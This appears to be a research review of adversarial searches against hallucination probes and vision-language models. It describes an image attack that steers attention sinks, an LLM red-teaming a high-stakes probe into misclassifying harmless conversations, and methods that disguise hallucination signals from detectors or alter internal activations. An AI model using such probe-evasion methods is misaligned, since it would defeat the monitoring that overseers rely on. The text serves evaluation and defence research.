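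The labels do help an attacker. Giving the rewriter one label as a hint raised the average success rate within 20 attempts from 28.9% to 62.9%. But five labels gave only 31.8%, and ten gave 43.4%. A hint might also help just by encouraging bolder rewriting. *Dive into Ambiguity* suggests, based on the size of the improvement, that about half the labels are valid, but that doesn't follow.

Labels like these would make a good baseline for a probe. If a classifier that uses only a prompt's length and style predicts failure as well as a probe on the activations does, we don't need to assume the activations contain a special signal.

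### Searching for a high score

The second way to join the two lines of work starts with a direction w and searches for a prompt that

maximises w · h(x) − λ × s(x) over prompts x equivalent to x₀

where s(x) is the average improbability of the prompt's tokens and λ sets how heavily to penalise unnatural text. The objective no longer names a wrong answer. That could be an advantage, because the search might turn up kinds of failure that nobody thought to ask for.

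In the same equation example, a search that uses the direction (2, 4) from the uncorrected pairs can select a prompt that the model answers correctly. The original wording scores 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6, and the rewording that produces the wrong answer scores 26. Suppose the search also tries "Find the number whose value, upon undergoing a doubling, comes to 24", which has an activation of (1, 8). This prompt scores 34, so the search selects it, although the model correctly answers 12. With the corrected direction (2, 0), the rewording that produces the wrong answer scores 6 and the other two prompts score 2, so the search would select the rewording that produces the wrong answer.

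The tools for such a search already exist. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) introduced a version of the gradient search that raises the activation of a chosen internal feature while keeping the text fluent. The search keeps a population of prompts, each with a different value of λ, so the researcher can see how much fluency is lost as the activation rises. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method and two extensions of it to 205 sparse-autoencoder features. *ADAPT* (2026) presents another method for the same task and describes the prompts that the original search found in Gemma 2 2B as moderately interpretable.

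Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in the same model, Gemma 2 2B. A researcher could take a question about an invented person, search for a wording that activates the known-name feature, and see whether the model starts making things up. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

Graham and colleagues also describe a search that met its objective in an unhelpful way. In one task, the text describes economists studying a politician's healthcare plan, and the search had to edit the preceding sentence so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely through its medical meaning but gave no reason to think the plan was reckless.

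### Steering attention through an image

In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to using an internal signal as the search objective for hallucination. They studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later tokens. They found that image descriptions match the image less well after a sink token, which is often a comma or an article.

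Their attack makes small changes to an image's pixels to create such a token. It minimises

attention loss + α × embedding loss

The first term falls as later tokens attend more to the chosen token. The second falls as that token's activation becomes more like the average activation of the whole input. Neither term includes a target sentence or measures whether the description is true. This search is much easier than one over words because pixels can change by tiny amounts.

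GPT-4 then compared each description with human-written notes about the image. The table shows the share of sentences GPT-4 judged to contain a hallucination when each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Random noise of the same strength is the control.

| Model | Original image | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 57.4% | 65.1% |
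| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 51.8% | 56.3% |

The attack beat noise by about 5 to 8 points, a modest but consistent gain, but with changes of up to 2 it did no better than noise on MiniGPT-4 or Shikra. The experiment at least has the right structure, because the search optimises an internal signal and a separate judge decides whether the output got worse.

The result provides less support for attention sinks as the cause of hallucination. An optimised change to an image may alter more than attention, and random noise is a weak control. A stronger control would optimise the pixels for an unrelated attention pattern. Because the signal combines an attention pattern with a similarity between activations, the result also provides little evidence about whether a single hallucination direction exists.

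### When the search fools the probe

A search for inputs that maximise a probe's score will also find inputs that the probe misclassifies. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) shows how quickly this can happen with a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on datasets it was not trained on. GPT-5 repeatedly wrote harmless conversations meant to trigger the probe, using feedback on which earlier attempts had worked. Its success rate was 20% in the first batch and 88% in the second half of the run. One successful example asked for a fictional government briefing on a financial crisis, clearly marked as a class exercise.

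Blandfort and Graham could tell these were errors because a separate model judged how much was at stake, though they sometimes disagreed with it. If they had looked only at the probe's scores, the search would have seemed very good at finding high-stakes conversations.

Hallucination probes can also produce mostly false alarms, even before a search starts to exploit their mistakes. Suppose a search tries 270 equivalent rewordings of a question, the most that SECA considers, and three of them make the model answer wrongly. A probe that catches all three and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag about 30 prompts, and the model will answer about 27 of those correctly. Optimising the probe's score could raise the proportion of false alarms, because the search will move towards wordings unlike anything in the probe's training data.

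The remedy is to have a judge that doesn't see the probe's score compare each answer with the known correct one, and do the same for answers to equivalent rewordings drawn at random. If the highest-scoring prompts fail no more often than the random ones, the search has found errors in the probe. If they fail much more often, the direction has predicted model behaviour that wasn't in the data it was trained on.

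A probe can also miss hallucinations. *CORVUS* (2026) describes an adversary that alters the model itself to disguise the internal signals that hallucination detectors use, but leaves the text nearly unchanged.

*H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang, 2026) is an example of using a probe as the main measure of success. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on about 200 examples from TruthfulQA and HaluEval, using the activation at the end of a question and its answer. The AUROC was 0.75 for a very small model and 0.89 to 0.90 for three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The H-Nodes are the 50 numbers in the activation with the largest positive weights in the probe.

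Despite its name, the attack involves no adversarial input. Software intercepts the activation at one layer while the model runs and raises the H-Nodes:

hⱼ′ = hⱼ + α × c × max(0, bⱼ − hⱼ)

Here bⱼ is a reference value for node j, c is the attacker's probe score and α sets the strength. An attacker would need control of the computer that runs the model, so the experiment doesn't show which prompts cause hallucination. The defence instead lowers any H-Node that exceeds a level typical of truthful answers.

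Yocam and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different training data, and their sets of 50 nodes shared only 7 to 18 members. Cavus and colleagues found similar instability in H-Neurons. Because the overlap was so small, one pass of the defence cancelled only 3% to 8% of the attack. Repeated passes, each targeting the nodes that were still too high, cancelled between 12% and 69%.

All these percentages come from the attacker's probe. Yocam and colleagues tested the defence on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was between 24% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the defence changed it by at most one percentage point. They describe the test as a check that the defence does no damage, and leave whether it reduces hallucination to future work.
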